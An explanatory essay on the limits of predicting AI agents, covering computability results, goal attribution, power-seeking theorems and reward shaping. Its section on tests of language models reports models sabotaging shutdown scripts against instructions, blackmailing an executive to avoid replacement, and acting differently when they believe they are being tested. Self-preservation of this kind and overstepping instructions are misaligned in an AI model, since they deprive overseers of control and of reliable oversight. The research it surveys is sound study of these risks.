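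These theorems don't show that more capable agents are harder to predict, because they apply to unintelligent programs as well as intelligent ones and limit a superintelligent forecaster's algorithms as much as ours. They rule out only a single method that works for *every* program. Someone may still be able to prove what a particular program will do. Yampolskiy (2020) himself says in *On Controllability of AI* that we can verify a fixed program for noughts and crosses from its source code.

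Designers can also build a system so that important properties are easy to prove. Suppose the booking agent can pay only through a short separate program, which keeps a running total and declines any payment that would take it above €300. An engineer can read that program and prove that the agent will never spend more than €300, whatever the language model does, without predicting any of its bookings. The proof assumes that the agent has no other way to pay and can't alter the program, so she has to check both.

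A checker can also reject any program it can't verify. It would reject some harmless programs but would never approve one that leaks. Rice's theorem allows this, because it rules out only a checker that always gives the right answer for both harmless programs and ones that leak.

The theorems strictly apply to machines with unlimited memory. Palessandro (2026) notes in *Prestatability in the Macroscopic Limit* that a deterministic system with finitely many states must eventually repeat itself, so an exhaustive search could in principle determine what it will ever do. This seldom helps in practice, because even 300 bits of memory have $2^{300}$, or about $2\times10^{90}$, possible states, more than the estimated number of atoms in the observable universe.

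The mathematician and physicist Stephen Wolfram makes a related claim, which he calls *computational irreducibility*, that for some programs there is no quicker way to learn what they will do than to run them. But Yampolskiy cites work by the physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld, who found that simplified models could predict the large-scale behaviour of some irreducible systems while leaving out the small-scale detail. A general prediction can therefore take little computation even when an exact one requires running the whole program.

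### Agents that react to forecasts

An agent that learns of a forecast can act against it, like Turing's contrary program. Suppose an agent hears the announced probability $p$ that it will choose heads, then chooses tails if $p$ is at least 0.5 and heads otherwise. The forecaster's Brier score on that choice will be at least 0.25 whatever she announces. A colleague who hears the announcement can still score a perfect 0 if she keeps her own forecast private, because the agent can't act against a forecast it doesn't hear.

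An accurate forecast is possible when the agent reacts more mildly to what it is told. Suppose an agent told it will overspend with probability $p$ then overspends with probability $0.8-0.6p$. If the forecaster announces 0.5, the true probability becomes $0.8-0.3=0.5$, so the forecast is accurate. An accurate forecast always exists if the agent's probability changes continuously with the announced one, but a forecaster who doesn't know how the agent reacts may have trouble finding it.

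Agents can also react to forecasts that nobody announces, by working out what others expect. In *On the impossibility of predicting the behavior of rational agents*, Foster and Young (2001) study two players, A and B, who each turn a penny to heads or tails once a day. A wins if the pennies match, and B wins if they differ. If the loser always pays a dollar and both players care only about the money, then in equilibrium each chooses at random with equal probabilities. Each can then predict the other's probabilities but not the other's next choice.

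Foster and Young then replace the dollar with an ice cream cone, a milk shake, a coke or a bag of chips, depending on how the pennies fall. Neither player knows how much the other values each prize. Suppose B seems to be alternating, so A expects tails. A wants to match, so he will certainly play tails. But if B is a good forecaster, she will foresee this and play heads, which makes A's forecast wrong. For both to forecast well, at least one of them must be choosing at random.

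A perfectly rational player chooses at random only if both options are worth exactly the same to her. If B thinks that A will play heads with probability 0.127, this requires

$$0.127\,u(\text{buy cone})+0.873\,u(\text{eat chips})=0.127\,u(\text{drink coke})+0.873\,u(\text{buy shake})$$

where $u$ is the value that B places on each outcome. The left side is the expected value of playing heads, and the right side is that of playing tails. B's tastes could have taken any values within a continuous range, while the days played so far can lead her to only finitely many forecasts. The probability of an exact tie is therefore zero. On any given day, at least one player is forecasting badly.

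This version assumes that players ignore the future. Foster and Young prove a similar result for players who plan ahead. It covers a class of two-player games in which one player's gain is roughly the other's loss and each player has small private differences in what they value. With probability 1, at least one player never learns to predict the other's probabilities, whatever rules the players use to learn from past play. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer had shown earlier that players do learn if their initial beliefs give some probability, however small, to the strategies their opponents actually use. In games like these, it is hard to find plausible beliefs that meet this condition.

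The two players are equally intelligent. Prediction fails because their tastes are hidden and both are perfectly rational, so neither chooses at random unless options are exactly tied. In the simple version, someone who knew B's tastes and her current forecast could predict her next choice with near certainty. Foster and Young also point out that an outside observer may see regular averages. For example, if each player bases forecasts on how often the opponent has played heads so far, and then picks the best reply, the long-run frequencies approach the equilibrium even though the players never learn to predict each other.

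### Unpredictable and unprestatable

In chess and in the penny game, the forecaster at least knows which actions are possible. The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman and his collaborators argue that in some systems she can't know even that. According to *Beyond Reductionism Twice* (2013), evolution is such a system, because each adaptation opens up new ways for life to evolve and so changes the set of possibilities in ways nobody can state in advance. Kauffman calls such a system *unprestatable*. In a merely unpredictable system, we can list all the possible paths beforehand but can't tell which one the system will follow.

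In *Artificial intelligence*, Roli, Succi and Kauffman (2026) apply the distinction to current AI systems and conclude that they are unpredictable to some extent but not unprestatable. For a language model's text, a count supports the second claim. If the model builds its output from a fixed vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments, there are exactly $10^{50}$ possible outputs of ten fragments. The count is less reassuring for an agent that acts in the world, because we can't tell from a list of every possible string which ones will open someone's account or count as accepting a contract.

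Palessandro shows mathematically how a system can have a fixed list of detailed states and still leave open which general descriptions we will need. He treats a general description as a way of grouping these states, such as putting every run that ends with a valid ticket in one group. Even ten states can be grouped in 115,975 ways. For a finite system, we could still find out which groupings will ever matter by checking them all.

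Palessandro constructs an infinite system in which we can list all the variables that might ever matter for a certain prediction, but can't always tell which of them will. The system simulates every computer program, and variable number $n$ matters only if program number $n$ stops when run on its own number. No algorithm can decide, for every variable, whether it will ever matter. Running the system for long enough will reveal any variable that does, but can't in general confirm that a variable never will. The example shows that such systems are mathematically possible, but gives no reason to think that any actual AI agent is one.

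Assigning probabilities is also harder, though still possible, when we can't list all the outcomes in advance. A forecaster can reserve some probability for "something not on my list" and estimate it from experience, although an article in Scientific American argues that meaningful probability statements seem impossible in this situation. Suppose she sorts 1,000 runs by the kind of behaviour they show and finds 12 kinds that occurred exactly once. A method that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, and credited to Turing, puts the chance that the next run shows a new kind at about 12 in 1,000, or 1.2%. The estimate assumes that conditions stay the same, and it doesn't indicate whether the new behaviour will be harmful.

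### Approving a design

Anyone who approves a capable agent has to do so without a list of its future actions. Arbital discusses this for an agent that designs its own successor or rewrites its own code. If the successor is more intelligent, the designer can't know exactly what it will observe, think or do. She can still reason about all of its possible actions at once, which Arbital calls *Vingean reflection*. For the booking agent, the statement to prove might be

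$$\text{for all } h \text{ and } a:\quad \pi(a\mid h)>0\ \Rightarrow\ \text{total spent after } a\le €300$$

In words, every action the policy might take leaves total spending at or below €300, whatever has happened so far. This holds even for bookings that nobody has imagined, and we can prove it because of the payment program.

This weakens the conclusion Yampolskiy draws from his proof, that unpredictability will forever make completely safe AI impossible. Even if we can't predict an agent's exact actions, we may still be able to guarantee that all of them have certain properties. To reach his conclusion, he would need to show that we can't guarantee the properties that safety requires.

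The difficulty is real for many of those properties. An engineer can define "spends at most €300" precisely and have a program enforce it, but "does nothing the traveller would object to" has no precise definition, and an agent that knows things its reviewers don't may break that rule in ways they wouldn't recognise. Reviewers can still reduce the problem by limiting what the agent can reach. If it can message only a fixed list of airlines, for example, they don't have to judge what it might write to anyone else.

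## When does attributing a goal to an agent yield real predictions?

To forecast what outcome an agent is working toward, an observer has to attribute a goal to it. She can always find a goal that fits everything the agent has done so far, but some goals would also fit anything it could do next. Attributing a goal yields a prediction only if the goal rules out at least one of the agent's possible next actions.

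### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways to predict a system. From the *physical stance*, we apply the laws of physics to its parts. From the *design stance*, we assume it works as designed, so we expect an alarm clock to ring at the time we set. From the *intentional stance*, we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it believes and wants, and predict that it will do what makes sense given those beliefs and desires.

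Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, compares the physical and intentional stances in John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. At every tick, a cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three turns on or stays on, and every other cell is off. Applying this rule predicts the grid perfectly. But the grid can contain a computer, which could play chess against itself. To predict its next move from the physical stance, an observer would have to track a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand ticks, whereas from the intentional stance she only has to look for White's best move.

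This shortcut can lead her to wrong predictions. The program may play badly, or debris from elsewhere on the grid may drift in and break it. Even when nothing goes wrong, Dennett estimates that in chess the intentional stance usually eliminates only 90% of the legal moves. In a position with 30 legal moves, that leaves three, so the observer's chance of naming the move rises from 1 in 30 to 1 in 3. This is a large gain but still far from an exact prediction.

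Dennett uses a picture of 900 dots, printed as black and white stripes with some noise, to explain when such a description is useful despite its errors. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. Sending "stripes, except for the following dots" takes fewer if the exceptions are rare. With 1% of the dots flipped at random, an efficient code for the exceptions needs about 73 bits. With 25% flipped, it needs about 730, and with 50% flipped, it needs all 900, so mentioning the stripes saves nothing. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list. Someone who can accept errors can leave out the exceptions, and at 25% noise "stripes" alone still gets three quarters of the dots right.

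How much error is acceptable depends on what the prediction is for. Dennett imagines two people, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next dot. Jones uses a simple pattern and budgets for many misses, while Brown uses a complicated one and misses only 5% of the time. Both can get rich, and Jones may do better because his forecasts take less work, so he can place more bets. A travel office might prefer Jones's approach and predict its booking agent's behavior by assuming that it wants a valid ticket within budget. An engineer who needs to know which sites the agent will visit might prefer Brown's.

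Dennett also accepts that two descriptions of the same person can be equally accurate overall and still disagree about a crucial case, such as whether she will take her own life. Each observer treats their own wrong predictions as noise, and there may be no further fact that makes one description right. Similarly, a goal that predicts 98% of an agent's actions may succeed mostly on ordinary cases and be wrong about the rare, serious ones.

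### Any behaviour maximises something

Economists and AI researchers usually represent a goal by a *utility function*, which assigns higher numbers to outcomes the agent prefers. Theorems such as John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's show that an agent whose preferences are consistent in certain ways acts as if it maximises the expected value of some utility function. Some writers on AI risk concluded from these theorems that advanced AI systems will pursue goals, because such systems should have fewer inconsistencies for others to exploit.

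The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that this conclusion doesn't follow, because *any* behaviour maximises some utility function. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, by the research group AI Impacts, illustrates his point with a creature that merely twitches on the ground. It perfectly maximises a utility function that equals 1 if the creature does exactly what it in fact does in each situation, and 0 otherwise. The group's *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* sets out the rest of the argument, that consistency therefore excludes no behaviour, even behaviour that nobody would call goal-directed.

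Such a utility function is useless for forecasting. For each of the 3.5 billion possible trajectories in the earlier booking example, there is a utility function that gives 1 to that trajectory and 0 to all the others. An observer can't pick the right function without already knowing what the agent will do.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow proves a related result for a single decision. If an agent can care about which option it chooses as well as about what follows, then for every option, infinitely many sets of desires make that option better than all the others. Learning only that the agent is rational therefore rules out none of its options.

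Attributing a goal to an agent becomes informative when the observer restricts what can count as a goal, because the agent's behaviour can then contradict the attribution. Suppose the observer considers only utility functions that depend on whether the ticket is valid and what it costs. An agent buys a €300 fare on Monday and an equally valid €250 fare on Tuesday, although both were on sale on both days. These choices maximise no function in that class except those that value the two fares equally.

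Another solution is to prefer simple goals. "The agent wants a valid ticket within budget" is a short description that covers thousands of runs. The utility function built from the agent's own actions is as long as a list of those actions, so it compresses nothing, much as a description of Dennett's picture saves no space when half of the dots are noise.

### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns the preference for simple goals into a calculation. It describes a *device* by a rule that links inputs to outputs, and an *agent* by the function it optimises. The same system can fit both descriptions. Newton's laws describe a falling stone better than "it wants to reach the ground", because only the laws explain why the stone follows a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "start heating when it's cold" and "keep the room near 20°C" are about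 equally simple. The agent description works better for the neural network that chose moves for the Go program AlphaGo, because "it wants to win" is simpler than the huge list of numbers needed to describe the network as a device.

The calculation starts with equal probabilities for the two descriptions and updates them by Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{agent}\mid\text{actions})=\frac{M_g}{M_g+M_d}$$

Here $M_g$ is the probability of the observed actions under the agent description, averaged over possible goals, and $M_d$ is their probability under the device description, averaged over possible rules. In general, each goal or rule can get a weight that halves with every extra bit needed to write it down, so a complicated goal starts with less weight than a simple one.

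The experiments use a triangle that moves up, down, left or right on a grid containing four coloured balloons, which are the possible goals. A device's move depends on what is directly in front of it and its last move, which gives 24 situations and $4^{24}$, or about 280 trillion, possible rules.

A worked case shows how the evidence builds up. Suppose the triangle moves right, through empty cells, and each move is the only best one for reaching the red balloon and a wrong one for the other three. After one move, both descriptions give the observed action a probability of 1/4, so the move is no evidence either way. After ten moves, $M_g$ is about 1/44 and $M_d$ is 1/286, so the probability of an agent is

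$$\frac{1/44}{1/44+1/286}\approx 0.87$$

If the next cell is also empty, the two descriptions give similar forecasts. The agent description assigns 92% to another move right, and the device description assigns 79%. Their forecasts differ more when the triangle meets a wall. The device description includes no data on walls, so it assigns 25% to each direction, while the agent description still assigns 92% to the move that leads round the wall to the balloon. Attributing a goal is useful because it yields predictions for situations that the observer hasn't seen. But if the triangle actually follows a device rule, the 92% forecast at the wall has no basis.

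The answer also depends on the observer's starting assumptions, as the paper's subtitle, "A Relative Definition of Agency", indicates. In one version of the method, Orseau and colleagues penalise rules that take a long time to compute but let the agent description work out its best actions without a similar penalty. Almost everything could then look like an agent, so they have to penalise goals to compensate.

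### Scoring a goal by what it predicts

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) introduces *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), which measures how much better than chance a goal predicts a policy.

1. Choose the agent's decision and a utility function $U$ that it might be maximising.
2. For each level of success that a policy could reach, find the most random policy that reaches it. This models an agent of that competence without assuming anything else about it. These policies have the form

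$$\pi_\beta(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U\mid a,s]}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U\mid a',s]}}$$

   where $s$ is the situation, $a$ is the action and $\beta$ measures competence. At $\beta=0$, the policy chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows, it chooses the best action more and more reliably.

3. Find the $\beta$ whose policy best predicts what the real agent does.
4. Take the average logarithm of the probability that this policy gives to the agent's actions, and subtract what random guessing among the $n$ available actions would get:

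$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_\beta\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\log\pi_\beta(a\mid s)-\log\tfrac1n\right]$$

Their example is a mouse with cheese to its left or right. It runs towards the cheese 80% of the time, and $U$ is +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The best-fitting policy also runs towards the cheese 80% of the time, which requires $\beta=\log 2$. The mouse's actions have an average log probability of $0.8\log 0.8+0.2\log 0.2=-0.50$ under this policy and $\log\frac12=-0.69$ under random guessing, so the score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69, the highest possible for a choice between two actions.

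A score of 0.19 means that knowing the goal multiplies the probability given to each choice by about 1.2 on average. That is a small advantage for one choice, but the factor grows to about 47 over 20 independent choices. The score doesn't depend on the scale of the utility function, and it is zero if the agent can't affect the outcome. A mouse that *avoids* the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19, because its behaviour is just as predictable from the cheese's position.

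MacDermott and colleagues also tested policies in a small grid world with a cliff and a gusty wind. As they made a policy more random, its score fell towards zero. They then kept the policies optimal but made the goal easier by enlarging the target from one square to as many as four, and the score for the official goal also fell. When many policies can achieve a goal, knowing the goal is less help in predicting which policy the agent has. Even a fully specified reward can leave several policies tied for best. A search over other goals still found one that predicted well, because the policies went to the nearest target squares and ignored the rest.

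MEG avoids the triviality objection only if the observer chooses sensible outcomes to measure. If the utility function can depend on the agent's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, including the twitching creature's. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that it wouldn't be very insightful to score a language model's goals with respect to the text it outputs. An agent can also get a misleadingly low score if it pursues something nobody thought to measure.

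MEG compares a goal's predictions with random guessing, so a thermostat that reliably keeps a room at 20°C can score very well. Orseau and colleagues instead compare them with those of a mechanical rule, which does about as well as the goal for a thermostat. In either case, a forecaster can use the goal to predict next week's temperature.

Neither score guarantees that the goal will predict well in new conditions. MEG counts only the situations the agent encounters, so two policies that differ in a single early choice can get very different scores if that choice leads them into different situations. The observer must also be able to run other policies in the same environment, which is easy in a grid world but hard on the open internet.

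### When nobody knows the goal

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described three ways to predict an agent's behavior. The first is *design*. If engineers can reliably give an agent a particular goal, we can predict that it will pursue that goal. The second is *inheritance*. An agent built by copying a human mind may keep that person's motives. The third, *instrumental convergence*, needs the least information about the agent and may allow predictions even when we can't identify its goal. Some things help with almost any goal, so we can expect agents with very different goals to seek them. Bostrom's examples are survival, keeping one's present goals, cognitive enhancement, better technology and more resources.

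Stephen Omohundro, a computer scientist, made a similar argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He expected advanced AI systems to improve themselves, to behave more rationally, to protect their utility functions and themselves, and to acquire resources and use them efficiently. He called these tendencies "drives" because he expected them to appear unless designers deliberately counteracted them.

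In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad points out that Bostrom's thesis combines two claims, that certain things would help an agent reach its goal and that agents will therefore pursue them. Gallow explains why the second doesn't follow from the first. A billion dollars would help him with many of his goals, but he doesn't try to become a billionaire, because the attempt would take too much time and probably fail. Similarly, an agent that wants only to deliver milk as soon as possible has no reason to stop and hoard resources, because that would delay the delivery.

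### The power-seeking theorem

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) prove a version of the second claim for idealised agents in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They use a *Markov decision process*, in which an agent moves between a finite number of states, each with its own reward, and ask which actions are best for *most* reward functions.

Suppose an agent must take one of two branches. The left branch lets it choose among three end states, and the right branch leads to only one. The agent stays in its end state forever and cares only about its long-run average reward. We don't know the rewards, so we model them as independent draws from the same continuous distribution. Ties then have probability zero, and by symmetry each of the four end states is equally likely to have the highest reward. The left branch is therefore best with probability 3/4. With $n$ end states on the left, the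 probability is $n/(n+1)$.

The theorem by Turner and colleagues doesn't require the rewards to be random. Any four different numbers can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways, and in 18 of them the highest number lands on one of the three states on the left. The theorem uses "most" in this sense, comparing a reward function with all the versions of it that swap rewards between states. If one set of long-run options contains a copy of another, the larger set is best at least as often as the smaller one.

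They define *power* at a state as the average reward an optimal agent could obtain from there, over many possible reward functions. If rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, the power at the start of the left branch is 3/4, the expected maximum of three draws, and on the right it is 1/2. Going left is therefore the power-seeking choice, and it is also best for most reward functions. In many environments, shutdown resembles the right branch, since it leads to one state with no way out. In the video game *Pac-Man*, being caught by a ghost ends the game, while staying alive keeps thousands of possibilities open, so survival is optimal for most reward functions, even though few of them resemble the game's score.

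The result helps a forecaster only a little. If she knows only the map, she can predict "left" with 75% confidence, which gives an expected Brier score of 0.19, compared with 0.25 for a 50% forecast. She still can't predict which of the three end states on the left the agent will choose. The advantage also depends on how far ahead the agent looks. If it cares only about the reward of the next state, each branch is equally likely to be best.

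### From random rewards to trained agents

Gallow investigates a similar question and reaches different conclusions. He imagines Sia, a superintelligent agent whose desires we sample at random. The sampling favours no outcome in advance, and how much she likes one outcome is independent of how much she likes another. Between any two options, she is equally likely to prefer either. With three or more, she is biased, in particular towards choices that leave less to chance and choices that allow more choices later.

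He also finds that Sia is biased towards keeping her desires. Suppose she can either keep them and then choose between prizes A and B, or change them in a way that will make her choose A. There are three possible outcomes, and keeping her desires lets her choose the better of two of them. If the values she assigns to the outcomes are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, each outcome is equally likely to be the best, so she keeps her desires with probability 2/3. Philosophers dispute whether this bias holds generally, and *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

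Gallow accepts much of what Turner and colleagues prove about options, but he denies that a bias towards options is a bias towards survival or power in the ordinary sense. In his counterexample, Sia can either safely end the game or play a round of Russian roulette. If she survives, she gets the same choice again. Most possible plans begin with a round of roulette, so an agent with random desires that commits to a plan in advance will probably play. An action that a bias makes more likely than the alternatives may also still be unlikely. Biases can conflict too. When a reader of his draft described a case in which the choice that opened more options was also less predictable, Gallow replied that he had no idea which bias would be stronger.

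Both arguments rely on treating reward functions alike, but real ones have structure. If the three end states on the left are so similar that any designer would give them the same reward, they count as one, and the left branch is best only half of the time. A designer may also choose a reward function from the minority that favours the right branch. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers try to specify good reward functions and that some reward functions are likelier than others, but they think it may be hard to find ones that don't reward harmful power-seeking.

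The theorem also assumes that the agent is optimal, which trained systems are not. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) relaxes this assumption and shows that similar tendencies arise in many other ways of making decisions, provided that they are *retargetable*. This means that changing some parameter, such as the reward function, can redirect them from one outcome to another. For example, an agent that takes the best branch 90% of the time and otherwise picks one at random will go left with probability $0.9\times0.75+0.1\times0.5=0.725$, compared with 0.75 for an optimal agent.

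The prediction therefore depends less on whether the agent is optimal than on whether the reward function describes what the agent pursues. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applies the prediction to trained systems only "insofar as learned policies optimize the reward function they were trained on". Training can produce an agent that pursues something else. To predict what that agent will do, an observer would need to know which goals training tends to produce, and she can't learn that by counting reward functions.

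### Tests on language models

Experiments can test these tendencies directly, although many leave the goal in dispute. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt and colleagues (2025) gave models block-stacking tasks. They measured how well each model handled the parts of a task, calculated how well it should do on the whole task if it used those abilities fully, and compared this with its actual performance. Most models fell short, and prompts meant to motivate them made only a moderate difference. Forecasters who assume a model will use all its skill to pursue a goal may therefore overestimate how well it will do.

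Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025), in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, tested whether models would let someone turn them off. Each model worked through simple maths problems on a computer and was told partway through that a script would shut the computer down before the model could finish. Several models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged the script. In some conditions they did so up to 97% of the time, even though the instructions explicitly told them not to interfere.

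This behaviour would fit either a drive to survive or a goal of only finishing the maths problems. The two goals lead to different predictions if the model is told clearly that allowing shutdown matters more than finishing. Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) tested this in the same environment and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini stopped resisting. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, they concluded that the models had misjudged which instruction took priority. The result counts against survival as a goal in itself, but it is compatible with instrumental convergence, which predicts that an agent will avoid shutdown to finish its task and will stop doing so if its goal changes.

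Schlatter and colleagues also found that models were *less* likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it appeared in the system prompt, where developers normally put their most authoritative instructions. Neither goal explains this result, so a forecaster would have had to learn it from experiments.

In *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch, Wright and colleagues (2025) put models in charge of a fictional company's email. The model discovered that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. The experimenters had deliberately closed off most other ways for the model to avoid replacement, so these figures are a poor guide to how often blackmail would occur in ordinary use. The models may also have been responding to an obviously staged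 story. When asked to consider whether the situation was a test, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of runs where it concluded the situation was real and 6.5% of runs where it concluded it was a test.

A change in the prompt can outweigh a model's general tendencies. Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steering Instrumental Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, gave Qwen3-30B tasks that offered chances for behaviour such as avoiding shutdown or copying itself. The model showed such behaviour in 82% of cases when a short text at the end of the prompt encouraged it, and in 3% when the text discouraged it.

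## Does a fixed reward fix an agent's behaviour?

An observer who knows an agent's reward function exactly may still be unable to predict what the agent will do, even if it maximises that reward perfectly. Several policies may tie for the highest expected reward, and the best action may change when the environment changes. Real agents often don't maximise their reward perfectly, and training may give them other goals. The ideal case is still useful because it shows how far the reward alone determines behaviour.

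### Seventy equally good routes

Take a grid of 5 by 5 cells. An agent starts in the top left corner, moves one cell at a time in any of four directions, and stops when it reaches the bottom right corner. Each step costs 1, so the agent takes as few steps as possible. It needs four moves right and four moves down, in any order, so the best total reward is −8 and the number of routes that earn it is

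$$\binom{8}{4}=70$$

An observer who knows the reward can be certain the agent will arrive after exactly 8 steps. If she has no reason to favour any of the 70 routes, her chance of guessing the right one is 1 in 70.

There are many more optimal policies than routes, because a policy specifies a move for every cell, including cells the agent never visits. In 16 cells, moving right and moving down are equally good. That makes $2^{16}$ = 65,536 optimal policies that never choose at random, and infinitely many that sometimes do.

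The reward fixes neither an agent's exact actions nor its general tendencies. Of the 70 routes, 36 pass through the centre cell, so an agent that picks one of the 70 at random crosses it in 51% of runs. An agent that tosses a coin wherever right and down are equally good crosses it in 37.5% of runs. An agent that always goes right until it reaches the edge never crosses it. All three agents are optimal, so the observer can't use the reward alone to work out how often an agent will cross the centre.

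If a wall blocks the centre cell, 34 routes of 8 steps remain. The forecast of 8 steps still holds, but an agent that used to cross the centre has to change its moves. A longer wall that fills the middle row except for one gap can force a bigger change. If the gap is at the left end, the agent must start with three moves down. If the gap is at the right end, the agent must make all four of its moves right before its second move down. Five shortest routes remain in each case, and none of them works in both. An agent with the same reward must therefore act differently depending on where the gap is.

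Designers often want to leave an agent free to choose how it earns its reward. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto advise in slides for their reinforcement learning textbook that a goal should specify what to achieve, not how. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a kitchen robot that maximises cleanliness. Its reward measures only cleanliness, but earning it takes complex behaviour and many abilities. We could forecast a clean kitchen from the reward, but to forecast the robot's next action we would also need to know what is dirty.

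A designer can make the route predictable by adding a tiny bonus. Suppose each of the 8 moves along one chosen route carries a penalty of 0.99 instead of 1. That route's total penalty is now 7.92. Every other shortest route differs from it in at least two moves, so its total is at least 7.94. The chosen route is now the single best one, so the observer can predict all 8 moves. But this works only if the agent can detect and act on a difference of 0.02.

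### Bonuses for progress

Most bonuses are meant instead to speed up learning. An agent that learns by trial and error may take a long time to first reach the goal, so designers often add rewards for progress along the way, a practice called *reward shaping*. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) investigated which of these bonuses leave the optimal policies unchanged.

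Some obvious additions to a reward change which behaviour earns the most. Suppose the designer of the grid adds 3 for every step towards the goal and takes nothing away for steps back. A step forward now earns 3 − 1 = 2 and a step back loses 1, so the agent gains 1 each time it steps forward and back. The direct route earns 16 and then ends. An agent that goes back and forth forever eventually earns more than any agent that reaches the goal.

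In slides with the same title as the 1999 paper, Klassen (2016) uses these numbers for a bicycle and then quotes a real case. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) rewarded an agent for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal but didn't punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

Ng and colleagues' solution is *potential-based* shaping. The designer gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, which is higher for more promising states. When the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$, it receives an extra reward of

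$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step the agent waits for it.

*Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives a short derivation of why this works. Each state's potential is added when the agent enters the state and subtracted when it leaves, so along a trajectory all the potentials cancel except the first and the last. If $G$ is the original total reward of a trajectory from $s_0$ to $s_T$, the new total is

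$$G'=G+\gamma^{T}\,\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

The starting state doesn't depend on the policy. The term for the final state vanishes in runs that go on forever if $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. For runs that end, *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the designer must set the potential of every final state to zero. Every policy's expected total then changes by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same.

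If the potential of a cell in the grid is minus its distance from the goal in steps, and there is no discounting, a step toward the goal earns −1 + 1 = 0 and a step away earns −1 − 1 = −2. Each of the 70 shortest routes now totals 0 instead of −8, and a 10-step route totals −2 instead of −10. Every route gains 8, so the same 70 are still best. But the problem is now much easier to learn, because even an agent that looks only one step ahead will find a shortest route.

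*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) corrects a common overstatement of the result. Single steps within a loop can still earn a positive bonus, but the agent can't raise its total by looping. If the designer of the faulty bonus above also subtracts 3 for every step back, stepping forward and back gives a total reward of −2, the same as with no bonus.

Ng and colleagues also proved that any other way of adding rewards for transitions may make a worse policy look best, unless the designer knows more about the environment. The only exception is multiplying all rewards by a positive number.

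Potential-based shaping therefore doesn't change what an observer should expect from an ideal agent, but it can affect how a real one behaves. Ng and colleagues found that good potentials substantially reduced learning time, so an agent with shaping may already be taking short routes halfway through training, while one without it is still wandering. And when several policies are optimal, two agents with different bonuses may settle on different ones, even though the same set is optimal for both.

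### Agents that randomise on purpose

A perfect maximiser always takes the best action, even if the second best is almost as good. Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies*, trained agents on a different objective, which pays for randomness as well as reward:

$$\sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[r_t+\alpha\,H(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t))\big]$$

$H$ is the policy's *entropy*, which is zero when the policy is certain to take one action and highest when all actions are equally likely. The *temperature* $\alpha$ sets how much entropy is worth compared with reward. For a finite list of actions, the best policy is

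$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha}}{\sum_{a'}e^{Q(s,a')/\alpha}}$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the expected total of reward and later entropy payments if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows the best policy afterwards. The formula matches the one that MacDermott and colleagues fitted to the mouse, with $\alpha=1/\beta$. There, the randomness modelled limited competence, whereas here the designer chooses it.

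Suppose three actions have values of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.5.

| Temperature | First action | Second action | Third action |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\alpha=1$ | 40% | 36% | 24% |
| $\alpha=0.1$ | 73% | 27% | 0.5% |
| $\alpha=0.01$ | 99.995% | 0.005% | almost 0% |

At a temperature of 0.1, an observer who knows the agent's values can be nearly sure that it won't take the third action. But if she predicts the first action, she will be wrong about 27% of the time, and studying the values further won't reduce that error.

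Multiplying every reward by 10 makes no difference to a maximiser, because the same policies remain optimal. For an entropy-regularised agent, it has the same effect as dividing the temperature by 10. In the table, that would raise the probability of the first action from 73% to 99.995%. Potential-based shaping does not change the probabilities. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that it lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, $\Phi(s)$, which cancels in the formula.

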